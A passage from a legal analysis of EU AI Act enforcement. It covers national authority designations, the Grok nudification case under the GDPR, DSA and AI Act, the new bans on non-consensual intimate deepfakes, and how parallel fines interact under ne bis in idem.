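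Luxembourg came closest to what the EDPB wanted. Its draft law makes the data-protection authority both the main market surveillance authority and the contact point. In Italy, another body now checks whether a chatbot carries an AI notice, even though the Garante, the country's data-protection authority, had more experience of acting against chatbots than any other authority in Europe. The Garante keeps its powers under the GDPR.

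### Data-protection authorities or other regulators?

Supporters of the EDPB's position can point to the EU's own institutions, whose use of AI the EDPS supervises. In *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, a speech to members of the European Parliament, the head of the EDPS recalled that many early commentators took this arrangement as a suggestion to the member states (Wiewiórowski, 2026). Data-protection authorities had also regulated AI before the Act existed. Under the EDPB's position, a company would deal with one office instead of two, and that office could compare a chatbot's AI notice with its privacy notice.

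Independence is another argument, since a ministry or government agency may also have to promote the AI industry. In June 2024 the European consumer organisation BEUC wrote to the member states about the need for independent authorities.

The main counterargument is that the AI Act regulates products in every sector. A data-protection authority knows little about lifts or medical devices, and many risks of AI involve no personal data. Wiewiórowski considers the scope of the market the main reason governments chose differently. *Ready, Set, Regulate* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that Ireland spread the work across existing regulators to get specialised oversight in each industry. Germany also looked beyond data protection but chose to concentrate the work, a decision that TÜV-Verband, the inspection companies' association, welcomed in *KI-MIG*.

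The EDPS's experience suggests that combining the roles simplifies coordination less than one might expect. According to Wiewiórowski, the EDPS set up a separate unit for the AI Act to keep that work organisationally independent of data protection. It is also considering new internal rules on how the two sides may share confidential information. Two units of the same authority can still cooperate more easily than two agencies, but they do not automatically have access to each other's files.

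Which regulator is best suited to enforce Article 50 depends on the duty. Any competent regulator can check whether a chatbot displays a notice. Testing a watermark requires engineers, and a telecoms or cybersecurity agency is more likely to have them. A data-protection authority has the clearest advantage with emotion recognition and deepfakes of real people, because both usually involve personal data and it has to examine them under the GDPR anyway.

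### How many countries have named their authorities

The deadline was 2 August 2025. The Commission's list of contact points covered seven countries in September 2025, and only Italy had been added by March 2026. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* noted that the national decision was still pending for three of the eight (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain).

The list makes the delay look somewhat worse than it was. Denmark, Finland and Hungary had already named their authorities by law or decree but did not appear on it. On 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute counted nine countries that had named both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which oversees the bodies that certify high-risk systems. Another twelve had named one of the two or had announced or proposed their choices. The other six, Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia,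 Estonia and Greece, had named neither. Germany was among the twelve, but its Federal Network Agency took up its role in late July, according to the agency's press release, *Bundesnetzagentur übernimmt zentrale Rolle bei der Umsetzung der KI-Verordnung* (2026). This brings the number of countries that have named both authorities to at least ten.

Other counts measure different things. CMS counts about 2,000 authorities and says that all member states complied with the duty to notify them. Its count includes every existing product regulator, even the Greek recycling agency, and few of these will deal with chatbots. Cabas Arráiz (2026), in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, found 72 bodies with AI Act duties in 30 countries, including three outside the EU. Two-thirds of the countries divide the work among several authorities. The survey lists Austria and Belgium as centralised because each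 has an obvious candidate, although neither had formally appointed one by June. It also lists the Netherlands as centralised, which does not fit the Dutch draft law.

Article 50 binds companies even in a member state that has not named an authority to enforce it, and data-protection and consumer authorities keep their own powers. But no authority in that state can fine a local firm under the AI Act for a missing label or take complaints about one under the Act. The European Commission can bring infringement proceedings against the state, but these usually take years.

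The delay matters little for the AI notices and marks of the best-known chatbots, because the AI Office supervises their makers. It matters much more for labels on deepfakes and published text, which the AI Office can enforce only against companies it already supervises, for instance when the maker of an image generator uses it for its own advertising. An advertising agency, political party or news website that uses somebody else's generator usually answers to a national authority, if its country has one.

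## Grok: one product under three laws

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X used Grok, a chatbot from X's sister company xAI, to digitally undress a great many strangers in photographs. Labelling such images as AI-generated does not help the people in them. Regulators responded under the GDPR and the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, and lawmakers added two bans to the AI Act. Ireland's DPC, the lead authority for both X and Meta, had already dealt with Grok in a dispute over its training.

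### Training on users' posts

X began using European users' public posts to train Grok on 7 May 2024. Meta, which planned similar training that spring, paused when the DPC raised concerns. X went ahead, and introduced an opt-out setting only in mid-July. In early August the DPC asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order to suspend, restrict or prohibit the processing, the first time it had used this power as a lead authority. On 8 August X agreed to stop using the posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August. It made the promise permanent on 4 September, and the court struck out the case.

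The DPC got its result within days of going to court, but by then X had been processing the posts for about three months. The case was settled, so no judge decided whether the training was lawful. The promise also left open what should happen to anything Grok had already learned from the posts.

On 11 April 2025 the Data Protection Commission (2025) opened an inquiry into whether X had trained Grok lawfully and transparently on the public posts of users in the European Economic Area. The inquiry covers only the training data that X's Irish company controlled, not data xAI collected elsewhere. If X relies on legitimate interest, it has a weaker case than Meta, which notified its users and gave them about six weeks to object before training began.

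### The images and the investigations

X has added Grok features to its platform since 2024, including image generation, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). From late December 2025, users could easily alter other people's photos by replying to a post with a short instruction, and the Grok account would publicly post the altered picture. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes pictures of children undressed, in sexualised positions and sometimes physically harmed.

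LexisNexis reported an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, that Grok had made three million sexualised images in a matter of days. Vergnolle cites the same organisation's estimate of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The organisation extrapolated both figures from a sample, and its category of sexualised images included people in swimwear and underwear. The figures therefore indicate the scale of the problem rather than the number of illegal images.

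On 9 January 2026 X limited the function to paying subscribers, and a few days later it said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes. The Commission then opened a formal investigation under the DSA on 26 January (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026), and the Data Protection Commission (2026) announced a second GDPR inquiry on 17 February.

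Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require very large platforms such as X to assess and mitigate systemic risks (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). In the DSA, this term means the risks of a platform, such as the spread of illegal content, whereas in the AI Act it means the risks of the most capable models. The Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and mitigated the risks of adding Grok. ICT Business' *EC Launches Probe Into X Over Grok Issues* reports that the Commission is also examining whether X submitted a special risk report before launching functions with a critical impact. X could therefore have breached the DSA by skipping the assessment even if nobody had ever misused Grok, though one harmful image does not prove a breach.

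The DPC's second inquiry concerns the pictures themselves and how X prepared for a function that could produce them. Figueiredo and Brandstätter (2026) noted in *X faces formal Irish data-protection probe over Grok’s sexualized images* that, when the inquiry began, the European debate about Grok had largely been about the DSA and the AI Act.

| Case | Legal question | Evidence the body can demand | What it can order |
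|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, training; DPC, since April 2025 | Did X have a legal ground for training on public posts, and did it inform users properly? | Any information it needs; access to data, equipment and premises | A ban on the processing; erasure of data; a fine of up to 4% of worldwide turnover |
| GDPR, images; DPC, since February 2026 | Did X have a legal ground for making and publishing the images, design the function with data protection in mind, and assess its impact first? | The same | Changes to the function or a ban on it; erasure of images; a fine of up to 4%, or 2% for failings in design and impact assessment alone |
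| DSA; Commission, since January 2026 | Did X assess and mitigate the risks of adding Grok to its platform? | Documents, interviews and inspections; access to databases and algorithms | Urgent interim measures; binding commitments; an order to comply; a fine of up to 6%, plus daily penalties |
| AI Act; AI Office, no case known | Can Grok still produce banned images because it lacks reasonable safeguards? | Documents and inspections; access to the system | Corrective measures; withdrawal from the market; a fine of up to 7% |

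Vergnolle, writing on 3 December 2026, treats the Commission's case as undecided. No decision is known in either Irish inquiry.

### Why a fake picture is personal data

Information is personal data if it relates to someone whom others can identify by means they are reasonably likely to use, as a text from the Council of the European Union (2026) restates. Such a picture can therefore be personal data, although X might argue that it contains no information about anyone because the body is invented and the scene never happened.

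Suppose a woman posts a holiday photo under her own name and a stranger uses Grok to undress her in it. People who know her face can identify her in the altered picture, and so can others, because it appears in the replies to her own post. The picture also relates to her under the Court of Justice's 2017 *Nowak* judgment, which held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. Here the content is her face, the purpose may be to humiliate her, and the effect may be that colleagues treat her differently.

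The picture can be personal data even if it is false. The GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected, which would make no sense if false information could not be personal data. A false statement by ChatGPT that someone has been to prison is personal data for the same reason.

X therefore needs a legal ground for using the original photo, generating the new one and publishing it. The woman did not agree to this, although the stranger who typed the instruction did. It is hard to see what legitimate interest X could have that outweighs hers.

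X's better defence is that the stranger decided what to make and X only supplied the tool. In December 2025, however, the Court of Justice held the operator of a Romanian advertising site responsible as a controller for a fake advert in which an anonymous user had presented a woman as offering sexual services. X seems at least as closely involved as that operator, since it chose to offer the function and to let the Grok account publish the results.

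The GDPR does not apply to a picture that nobody can link to a real person, even if it shows the sexual abuse of an invented child. The AI Act now covers this gap, among others.

### What the new bans cover

Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 of the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that generate or manipulate two kinds of material:

- realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent;
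- child sexual abuse material as the EU's 2011 directive on the subject defines it, unless national law provides a defence, for example for police work.

The Act prohibits a provider from putting a system on the market in only two situations, because a ban on every system capable of producing such material would cover most image generators. In the first, the system is meant to produce the material, as nudification apps are. In the second, the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that users can get without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse.

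Grok as it worked in early January 2026 would probably have fallen into the second category, at least if its output showed intimate parts or sexual acts. Users needed only a photo and a sentence, and the same request worked repeatedly. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025.

The ban does not require perfect filters. Under Recital 12 of the European Union's AI Omnibus, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of it. The wording of Article 5, "reliably prevent", sounds stricter. A filter that stopped 99.9% of a million attempts would still let 1,000 pictures through, and a company and its regulator could easily disagree about whether that is adequate. Companies also have to comply before they know the final version of the Commission's guidelines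 for the bans. The Commission is consulting on a draft until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

The ban on intimate images also leaves out much of what happened on X, where many users asked Grok to put women in bikinis or underwear. Recital 12 excludes realistic but partial nudity that reveals no intimate parts, so a system that puts a colleague in an opaque bikini without her consent does not breach this ban. Pictures of children in swimwear may fall outside the ban on child sexual abuse material, because the 2011 directive requires sexually explicit conduct or a depiction of sexual organs for primarily sexual purposes. The GDPR has no such threshold, so X needs a legal ground for the bikini picture just as it does for a nude one.

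The Act prohibits deployers only from using a system for the purpose of making banned material. A private person who digitally undresses a classmate in a photo for fun is not a deployer, so the prohibition does not apply to them and criminal law has to deal with such users. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to make it a crime by June 2027 to create and publish sexually explicit deepfakes without consent where this is likely to cause serious harm.

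Consent has to come from the person in the picture. A company that sells a tool for making intimate images of real adults should have a reliable way to collect and prove that consent. Clothes try-on apps that show no intimate parts remain lawful, as does changing the background of an existing nude photo.

### How far the scandal prompted the bans

The AI Omnibus that the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned deadlines and paperwork and contained no such ban. On 16 January 2026, with the scandal still in the news, members of the European Parliament from groups ranging from the centre-right to The Left called for one (Sumsub, 2026). Parliament backed the idea by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions (heise online, *EU Parliament wants to ban Nudifier apps*), and reached a deal with the Council on 7 May (European Commission, *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*,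 2026).

The scandal very probably explains the timing. Nudification apps had existed for years, and the AI Omnibus happened to be the next available law. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, told Euronews (2026) that people saw a "lacuna in the law" on deepfakes and saw the Omnibus as an opportunity to close it. The recitals refer to nudification apps in general and do not mention Grok. But a ban aimed only at those apps would not have needed a rule on general-purpose tools with poor safeguards, of which Grok was the obvious example.

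Vergnolle doubts that new provisions were the best answer, since the EU could have enforced the DSA more vigorously. She has a point about Grok inside X, but the DSA does much less about other tools. Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* points out that the DSA applies to AI tools integrated into a platform but may not apply to separate nudification apps. A website that undresses people in photos and sends the results only to the customer is not spreading anything on a platform. The AI Act can still prohibit that website from offering the tool.

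Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU on 3 December, only a day after the ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Enforcement will be difficult because national authorities supervise most of these sites, and some countries have not named an authority. While lawmakers were finalising the ban, a national communications regulator told Tech Policy Press that the practical arrangements were "not yet fully defined at the EU level" (*EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*).

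The DSA can help indirectly. Euronews' *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect* (2026) reports that the Commission is asking Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading on their platforms. An app maker with no office in Europe can ignore a national regulator's letter more easily than it can do without app stores and advertising.

### Why Grok answers to the AI Office

Under Article 75, only the AI Office can enforce the new bans against Grok's provider, because Grok is built into X, a very large platform. The separate Grok app and website would also come under the AI Office, because xAI makes both the system and the model.

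The Commission thus enforces both the DSA and the AI Act against Grok, though through different departments. Under Recital 32 of the AI Omnibus, they should start with the platform's risk assessments, mitigation measures and audits under the DSA. According to Vergnolle, however, none of X's three annual risk reports mentions Grok as a potential risk. One report describes child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but rates its spread as a low risk. Vergnolle examined the three forms in which Grok is available and concluded that it is either part of X's own service or a related system, and that X had to assess it either way. X may, however, regard Grok as a separate service.

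The departments can coordinate, but under the same recital they may use information from a DSA case in an AI Act case, or the reverse, only if the company agrees. If X handed over records of failed safety tests in the DSA case, the AI Office would have to request them again or get X's permission. X would cite the recital, although it is not binding in itself.

### Which law could have caught the problem first

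The DSA gave the Commission the earliest opportunity to act. X had to assess new functions with a critical impact before launching them, and it added Grok in 2024. X's public risk reports did not cover the chatbot, so the Commission could have asked about the omission well before anyone used Grok to undress people in images. The DSA is weak here because it leaves the first assessment to the platform, and a regulator has to notice what is missing.

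The GDPR also required X to carry out an impact assessment before launching a function likely to pose a high risk to people. But a company has to consult the authority about its assessment only if it finds high risks that it cannot reduce, so the DPC was unlikely to see the problem before the first pictures appeared. After that, the DPC had a simpler case than the Commission, because a single picture without a legal ground breaches the GDPR.

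The AI Act's ban did not yet apply to the pictures of January 2026, but if it had, a breach would have been easier to prove than under the other two laws. An official could have used photos of adults who had consented to the test but not to being undressed, typed a few instructions and recorded what Grok produced, without needing a victim's complaint or X's internal documents. Tests involving child sexual abuse material need more care, though recital 13 accepts legitimate safety testing. Most providers do not have to show anyone a system like Grok before launching it, so the AI Office would have had to run the test on its own initiative.

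The woman with the holiday photo can try to get the picture removed by reporting it to X under the DSA, which requires platforms to deal with such notices in a timely way, or by asking for erasure under the GDPR. The AI Act lets her complain to an authority but gives her no right to have the picture taken down.

### Better protection or slower answers?

X announced its restrictions before the EU opened any formal proceedings, so those proceedings did not stop the pictures. Regulators may still have influenced X. The Commission had ordered it in early January to preserve its documents on Grok, and the DPC says it had been in contact with X since the first media reports. X also faced pressure from other authorities, so it is unclear which pressure worked. European Business Magazine's *EU Opens Formal Investigation Into X Over Grok’s Sexualised AI Deepfakes* lists a British data-protection investigation,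 a French criminal raid on X's Paris offices, and bans in Indonesia and Malaysia.

A final answer under the DSA could take years. Crowdfund Insider's *Grok Targeted by EU for Possible DSA Transgressions* (2026) reported that the Commission opened its first case against X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million on 5 December 2025 for breaching transparency rules, the first fine under the DSA. At that pace, a decision on Grok would come in early 2028. Compliance and appeals take more time. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reported that the Commission approved X's plan to fix its DSA breaches only in July 2026. The United States has announced that it will join the court challenge to the fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. The DPC is no faster, as its inquiry into Grok's training has been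 running for almost 20 months.

The parallel cases do not appear to be delaying each other. The DPC opened its second inquiry three weeks after the Commission's without waiting for the outcome, and each procedure is slow on its own. But the overlap means X has to explain the same function to two regulators, and the rule against double punishment may complicate a second fine.

In return, people get wider protection. The DPC can act on a bikini picture that the AI Act permits, the Commission can act on X's failure to make a risk assessment, and the AI Office can act on a system that makes pictures of invented children. Having two regulators also gives some protection against political pressure. Vergnolle describes intense pressure from the US administration on the EU to scale back enforcement of the DSA. If the Commission gave in, the DPC could still finish its own case.

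Speed depends more on what regulators do at the start than on the number of proceedings. In August 2024, the DPC got X to suspend its training within days by going to court. The DSA lets the Commission impose interim measures where there is a risk of serious damage to users. Either regulator could have tried to have the editing function switched off in the first week of January, when doing so would have spared the most people.

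## When two authorities judge the same conduct

The DPC and the European Commission are examining Grok under different laws. But each may have to answer questions that the other is responsible for, and both may fine X over the same pictures. The EU's Court of Justice has dealt with both problems in competition cases, but not yet under the AI Act.

### A competition authority applies the GDPR

In February 2019 the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, ordered Facebook to change its terms of use. To open an account, people had to let the company collect data about what they did outside Facebook, on Instagram and on other firms' websites and apps, and link the data to their accounts. The authority prohibited this for users in Germany unless they consented, and said that consent did not count if people had to give it to use the network. It based the order on competition law, arguing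 that Facebook had abused its dominant position, mainly because the data collection did not comply with the GDPR.

Facebook, now Meta, went to court five days later. The judges in Düsseldorf doubted that a competition authority could decide whether a company complies with the GDPR, and asked the Court of Justice of the European Union. In *Meta Platforms Inc. v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the court answered that it could, if it needed the finding to establish the abuse. The GDPR does not prevent this. The court added that personal data matter so much to competition between digital companies that competition authorities cannot ignore data protection rules.

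But the competition authority must first find out what the data-protection authorities have done:

| Situation | What the competition authority must do |
|---|---|
| A competent data-protection authority or the Court of Justice has already ruled on the same or similar conduct | Accept the ruling on the GDPR; it may still draw its own conclusions under competition law |
| The scope of an earlier decision is unclear | Consult the data-protection authority |
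| A data-protection authority is investigating the same or similar conduct | Consult it and establish whether to wait for its decision |
| Nobody is investigating, but the competition authority sees a breach of the GDPR | Consult the data-protection authority |
| The data-protection authority has no objection, or does not reply within a reasonable time | It may continue |

The Bundeskartellamt appeared to have met this standard. In October and November 2018 it contacted Germany's federal data-protection commissioner, the Hamburg authority and the DPC. None of them was investigating similar facts, and none objected. Consultation can therefore be fairly light. Here it took place only three or four months before the decision. The court did not say how long a "reasonable time" is.

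### Does the duty to consult bind the AI Office?

The ruling concerns national authorities, but the court based the duty to consult on the principle of sincere cooperation, which also binds the Commission. *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, a commentary in the journal *European Papers*, suggests that the same reasoning could apply to the Commission and give it more options for supervising digital markets.

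The AI Office may need to consult a data-protection authority when it enforces the new ban on intimate images, which applies only if the person pictured has not consented. Recital 12 of the European Union's AI Omnibus requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, which is practically the same standard as the GDPR's. Suppose an app obtains consent through a pre-ticked box. The AI Office and a data-protection authority would both have to decide whether that consent is valid for the same pictures. If the DPC had already held the consent invalid, the AI Office could not treat it as valid. The AI Office could still find no breach of the AI Act for another reason, for example because the pictures showed no intimate parts.

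The court relied on the absence of specific rules on cooperation between competition and data-protection authorities. The AI Act does contain rules on cooperation, and the Commission could object on that basis, but this is not a strong objection. The duty of sincere cooperation comes from the EU treaties, which rank above the AI Act, and the Act's cooperation rules do not cover cases where the AI Office interprets the GDPR.

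It is less clear whose interpretation the AI Office would have to follow. If a company has a lead authority, the other authorities concerned have had a chance to object to its decision, so the AI Office can reasonably treat that decision as their common position. A company without an EU base may receive conflicting decisions from, say, Italy and France, and the AI Office cannot follow both. The best solution is probably for the Commission to ask the EDPB for an opinion, which the GDPR allows on questions that affect more than one country.

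A data-protection authority may also have to interpret the AI Act, for example when it investigates a developer that relies on Article 4a to use data on ethnic origin for correcting bias. The Meta judgment does not cover this situation. But the duty of sincere cooperation is mutual, so the authority would be wise to consult the AI Office or the competent national authority before it interprets the article differently from them.

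### When the same facts can lead to two fines

Consultation helps the authorities agree on the law, but both may then want to fine the company. Article 50 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids trying or punishing anyone twice in criminal proceedings for the same offence, a rule known as *ne bis in idem*. The rule also covers administrative fines if they are criminal in nature, which depends on how national law classifies the offence, what kind of offence it is and how severe the penalty can be. Fines of hundreds of millions of euros that are meant to punish would very probably qualify. An order to delete data or withdraw a product is probably not criminal in nature, so the rule should not stop two authorities from each ordering a company to fix its product.

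The leading case concerns bpost, the Belgian postal company. In 2010 it changed its discounts for firms that collect and prepare mail for several senders. It began to base them on each sender's volume instead of the combined volume, which put these firms at a disadvantage. The postal regulator fined bpost €2.3 million in July 2011 for discrimination. In December 2012 the competition authority fined it another €37.4 million for abusing its dominant position through the same discount system. A Brussels court later annulled the postal regulator's fine because it found no discrimination, and bpost argued that the competition authority could not punish it for the same facts after that acquittal.

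In *bpost SA v Autorité belge de la concurrence* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained when the rule applies. There must be an earlier final decision on the merits, and both cases must concern the same company and identical facts, meaning events that are inextricably linked in time and space. Similar facts are not enough, but the two laws need not protect the same interests.

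Even then, a second fine is possible as an exception if the following conditions are met:

- The law provides for both sets of proceedings, under different legislation with different legitimate aims.
- Clear and precise rules let the company predict that its conduct may lead to two sets of proceedings, and that the authorities will coordinate them.
- The authorities do coordinate the proceedings and conduct them close together in time.
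- The penalties as a whole match the seriousness of the offences, and the second authority takes the first penalty into account.

The court left it to the Belgian judges to apply these conditions, but gave some guidance. It considered the 17 months between the two decisions short enough, given how complex competition cases are. It also said that a second fine is not disproportionate merely because it is larger than the first. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Ne bis in idem the final word* (2022) soon discussed what the judgment would mean for the Digital Markets Act, which suggests that lawyers did not see it as limited to postal services.

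On the same day, the court decided *Nordzucker*, in which two authorities applied the same law. The German competition authority had fined the sugar producer Südzucker over a cartel, and its decision mentioned a telephone call about the Austrian market. The Austrian authority then brought its own case. The court allowed this only if the German decision had not been based on the cartel's anticompetitive object or effect in Austria, as Elvinger Hoss' *CJEU clarifies "non bis in idem" in competition law* also explains. If it had been, the Austrian authority would have been punishing the same facts for the same purpose, which the bpost exception does not justify.

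*Nordzucker* matters most for companies without a lead authority. If the court applied the same reasoning to the GDPR, each of the dozen authorities investigating DeepSeek could fine the company for what it did to people in that authority's country, but two authorities could not both punish it for the effects in Italy. The same would hold for national market surveillance authorities pursuing the same nudification website under the AI Act.

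The requirement of a decision on the merits also matters for the ChatGPT case, where OpenAI has not been acquitted because the Rome court annulled the Italian fine only for lack of competence. If the court had cleared the company on the merits, the Irish authority probably could not have fined it for the same conduct, since both cases would have come under the GDPR and pursued the same aim.

### Applying the conditions to the GDPR and the AI Act

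A company can foresee that both the AI Act and the GDPR may apply to it. In *bpost*, the judges pointed to a recital in the EU's postal directive stating that the directive does not affect the competition rules. Article 2(7) of the AI Act likewise states that the Act does not affect the GDPR.

The two laws also have different aims, as the GDPR protects people's data and the AI Act makes AI products safer. This argument is less convincing for the ban on intimate images, because Recital 11 of the AI Omnibus lists private life among the things the ban protects. A company could therefore argue that both fines serve the same purpose. The AI Office could answer that the ban is meant to keep unsafe tools off the market, whether or not anyone has yet used them on a particular person.

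Coordination is the weakest point. In *bpost* the court had in mind a Belgian law that provided for cooperation and the exchange of information between the two regulators. German law also lets competition and data-protection authorities share personal data and trade secrets and use them in their proceedings. The AI Act has no comparable rule for the AI Office and the data-protection authorities, and they do not have to tell each other about new cases. If the AI Office fined a company after a final GDPR fine for the same facts, the company could argue that no rule had let it predict that the authorities would coordinate. The AI Office could cite the duty of sincere cooperation and show that it had consulted the data-protection authority, but a court might want something more specific. The second authority could therefore lose its fine because neither had a duty to notify the other.

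Timing could also be a problem. The rule against double punishment applies only once the first decision is final, so two authorities can investigate the same facts in parallel for years. If the AI Office waited until every appeal against a GDPR fine had failed before opening its own case, the proceedings would hardly be close together in time. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75c*, the AI Office has five years to fine the provider of an AI system it supervises, counted from the end of the infringement if it was continuing. It would therefore do better to start early and coordinate than to use up the five years.

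The rule applies only when both cases are against the same legal person. If a group's Irish subsidiary is the controller under the GDPR and its American parent is the provider under the AI Act, a fine on one may not prevent a fine on the other, even though both are calculated from the group's turnover.

### What the laws say about earlier fines

When national authorities calculate a fine under the AI Act, Article 99(7)(c) requires them to consider, as appropriate, whether other authorities have already fined the same company under other laws for the same act or omission. Article 75c, which the AI Omnibus added, extends this requirement to the AI Office when it fines the provider of an AI system.

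When setting fines for providers of general-purpose models under Article 101, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, proportionality, and any commitments the provider has made, including under a code of practice. The article does not mention fines under other laws.

The AI Office must consider an earlier GDPR fine if it fines OpenAI over ChatGPT, but it has no express duty to do so if it fines OpenAI over the underlying model. Lawmakers may not have intended this difference. When they gave the AI Office power over AI systems in 2026, they applied the rules for national authorities and left Article 101 unchanged.

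The difference matters less once the GDPR fine is final and concerns identical facts, because *bpost* then requires the Commission to take it into account anyway. It matters more while the company is appealing the GDPR fine. Article 99(7)(c) applies even if that fine is not final, but under Article 101 the company can only argue that ignoring it would be disproportionate. Recital 32 of the AI Omnibus would help the company less, since it refers only to fines in final decisions and mainly concerns AI in very large platforms and search engines.

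The second authority has good reason to wait until the first decision is final. In 2012 the Belgian competition authority took the postal regulator's fine on bpost into account when it calculated its own. A court annulled the postal fine in 2016, so bpost had received credit for a fine it no longer owed. None of these rules specifies how much credit a company should get or requires the second authority to subtract the first fine in full.

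If the AI Office decides first, the data-protection authority has to take the AI Act fine into account. The GDPR's list of factors for deciding on fines does not mention fines under other laws, but it allows the authority to consider other mitigating circumstances. The EDPB's draft guidelines of September 2026 on when to impose a fine could make this harder, because they create a strong presumption in favour of a fine unless the infringement is minor. In the last of their five steps, however, the authority considers whether a fine would be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and may depart from the standard approach. That step would be a suitable place to consider an existing AI Act fine.

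The AI Omnibus is more explicit about crimes. Someone who runs a nudification service may face both a fine under the AI Act and criminal prosecution, and recital 15 says that member states must still respect *ne bis in idem* in such cases.

### Example: a company with a turnover of €20 billion

For a company with a worldwide annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €800 million under the GDPR (4%), €600 million for breaching the duties of model providers (3%) and €1.4 billion for a banned practice (7%). Which of these can be combined depends on what the company did:

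| What the company did | Possible fines | Sum of the maximums | Are the facts identical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained a model on scraped posts without a legal ground and published no training-data summary | GDPR and model duties | €1.4 billion | Probably not |
| Offered an image generator without adequate safeguards, which undressed real people | GDPR and banned practices | €2.2 billion | Probably, at least in large part |
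| Failed to assess the risks of its model and offered an unsafe image generator built on it | Model duties and banned practices | €2 billion | Disputable |
| Trained a model unlawfully, published no summary and separately launched a nudification app | All three | €2.8 billion | Probably not |

In the first case, the company broke the GDPR by training a model on posts it could not lawfully use, and the AI Act by failing to publish a summary. These are separate acts, and either could have happened without the other, so *ne bis in idem* should not prevent two fines. The company has a better argument if the GDPR fine also punishes it for not telling people where their data came from, because it could say that it made a single decision to keep its sources secret. But the GDPR notice and the AI Act summary have different contents and readers, so a court might still treat the two omissions as similar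 rather than identical.

The bpost conditions matter most for the image generator, because the same pictures, made by the same function in the same weeks, could support both fines. Arguing that putting a system on the market and processing a particular woman's photo are separate acts would hurt the company's case, since separate acts can lead to separate fines without any special justification. The company would do better to accept that the facts are identical and argue that the two authorities did not coordinate. If that argument failed, Article 99(7)(c) would still require the AI Office to consider the GDPR fine.

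If the company neglected the risks of both its model and its image generator, the Commission would impose both fines under the AI Act. The bpost exception requires different legislation, so it would be hard to use if the facts were identical. The Commission could avoid this problem by deciding both matters together, since there would then be no earlier final decision. It could also base the fines on separate facts, such as poor protection of the model against theft.

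The total of €2.8 billion, or 14% of turnover, is a theoretical limit, because no authority has to impose the maximum. The Garante fined OpenAI about 1.58% of its turnover, though the Rome court later annulled the fine. The same percentage would be €316 million for this company. But no rule caps the combined fines under both laws. The GDPR caps only its own fines when a company breaches several of its provisions through the same or linked processing, in which case the total cannot exceed the maximum for the most serious breach.

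### The joint guidelines

The joint guidelines that the Commission and the EDPB are preparing could settle some of these questions, but their release date has slipped several times. In November 2025 the head of the EDPS expected them in early 2026 (Bertuzzi and Brandstätter, 2025, *Guidelines on EU AI Act and GDPR interplay ready early next year*). In March 2026 an EU official promised a draft for public consultation in the coming months and said it would not wait for the amendments to the two laws (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments*).

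No published draft is known as of early December 2026. A final version by the end of the year, which had seemed possible, is now very unlikely because the public must first have a chance to comment.

Officials' comments on the guidelines' contents mostly concern companies' everyday compliance. Gintarė Pažereckaitė, an EDPB legal officer, told an IAPP conference in June that the guidelines would cover transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability, with concrete examples. They may let a company combine the GDPR's data-protection impact assessment and the AI Act's fundamental-rights impact assessment in one document. According to Pažereckaitė, a company that needs the AI Act's assessment will most likely need the GDPR's as well, but not necessarily the other way round. The reported topics did not include fines or parallel investigations.

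The EDPB's finished guidelines on the Digital Services Act (DSA) give a better idea of what the joint guidelines might say about enforcement. In the consultation on them, public authorities asked for legal certainty, practical cooperation and no conflicting enforcement (EDPB, 2026). The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) apply the idea behind the Meta judgment in both directions, so regulators should consult each other whenever they have to examine whether a company complies with the law the other supervises. This includes the Commission, and applies even where a data-protection authority has no formal role under the DSA. The EDPB gives the risk of double punishment as one reason.

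If the joint guidelines follow this approach, the AI Office and the data-protection authorities will have to consult each other on cases like the pre-ticked consent box. The guidelines may also explain when a duty under the AI Act gives a company a legal ground for using personal data. The EDPB accepts that the DSA's rules on protecting minors can provide such a ground if the processing is necessary and proportionate. Similar guidance on the AI Act would help providers that must track serious incidents or test their models for systemic risks.

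The Commission would adopt the AI Act guidelines together with the EDPB, whereas it did not co-author the DSA guidelines. If the AI Act guidelines included a promise to consult, the Commission would find it harder to ignore because it would have made the promise itself. Such a promise would also help to meet the bpost condition on coordination, because companies could read in advance how the authorities intend to work together. But guidelines cannot add fines under other laws to the list in Article 101 or lift the AI Act's restrictions on sharing information.

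The guidelines on the AI Act may also take a long time to finish. The EDPB adopted the first version of its DSA guidelines in September 2025 and the final one in September 2026. At the same pace, a draft on the AI Act published in early 2027 would become final in early 2028.

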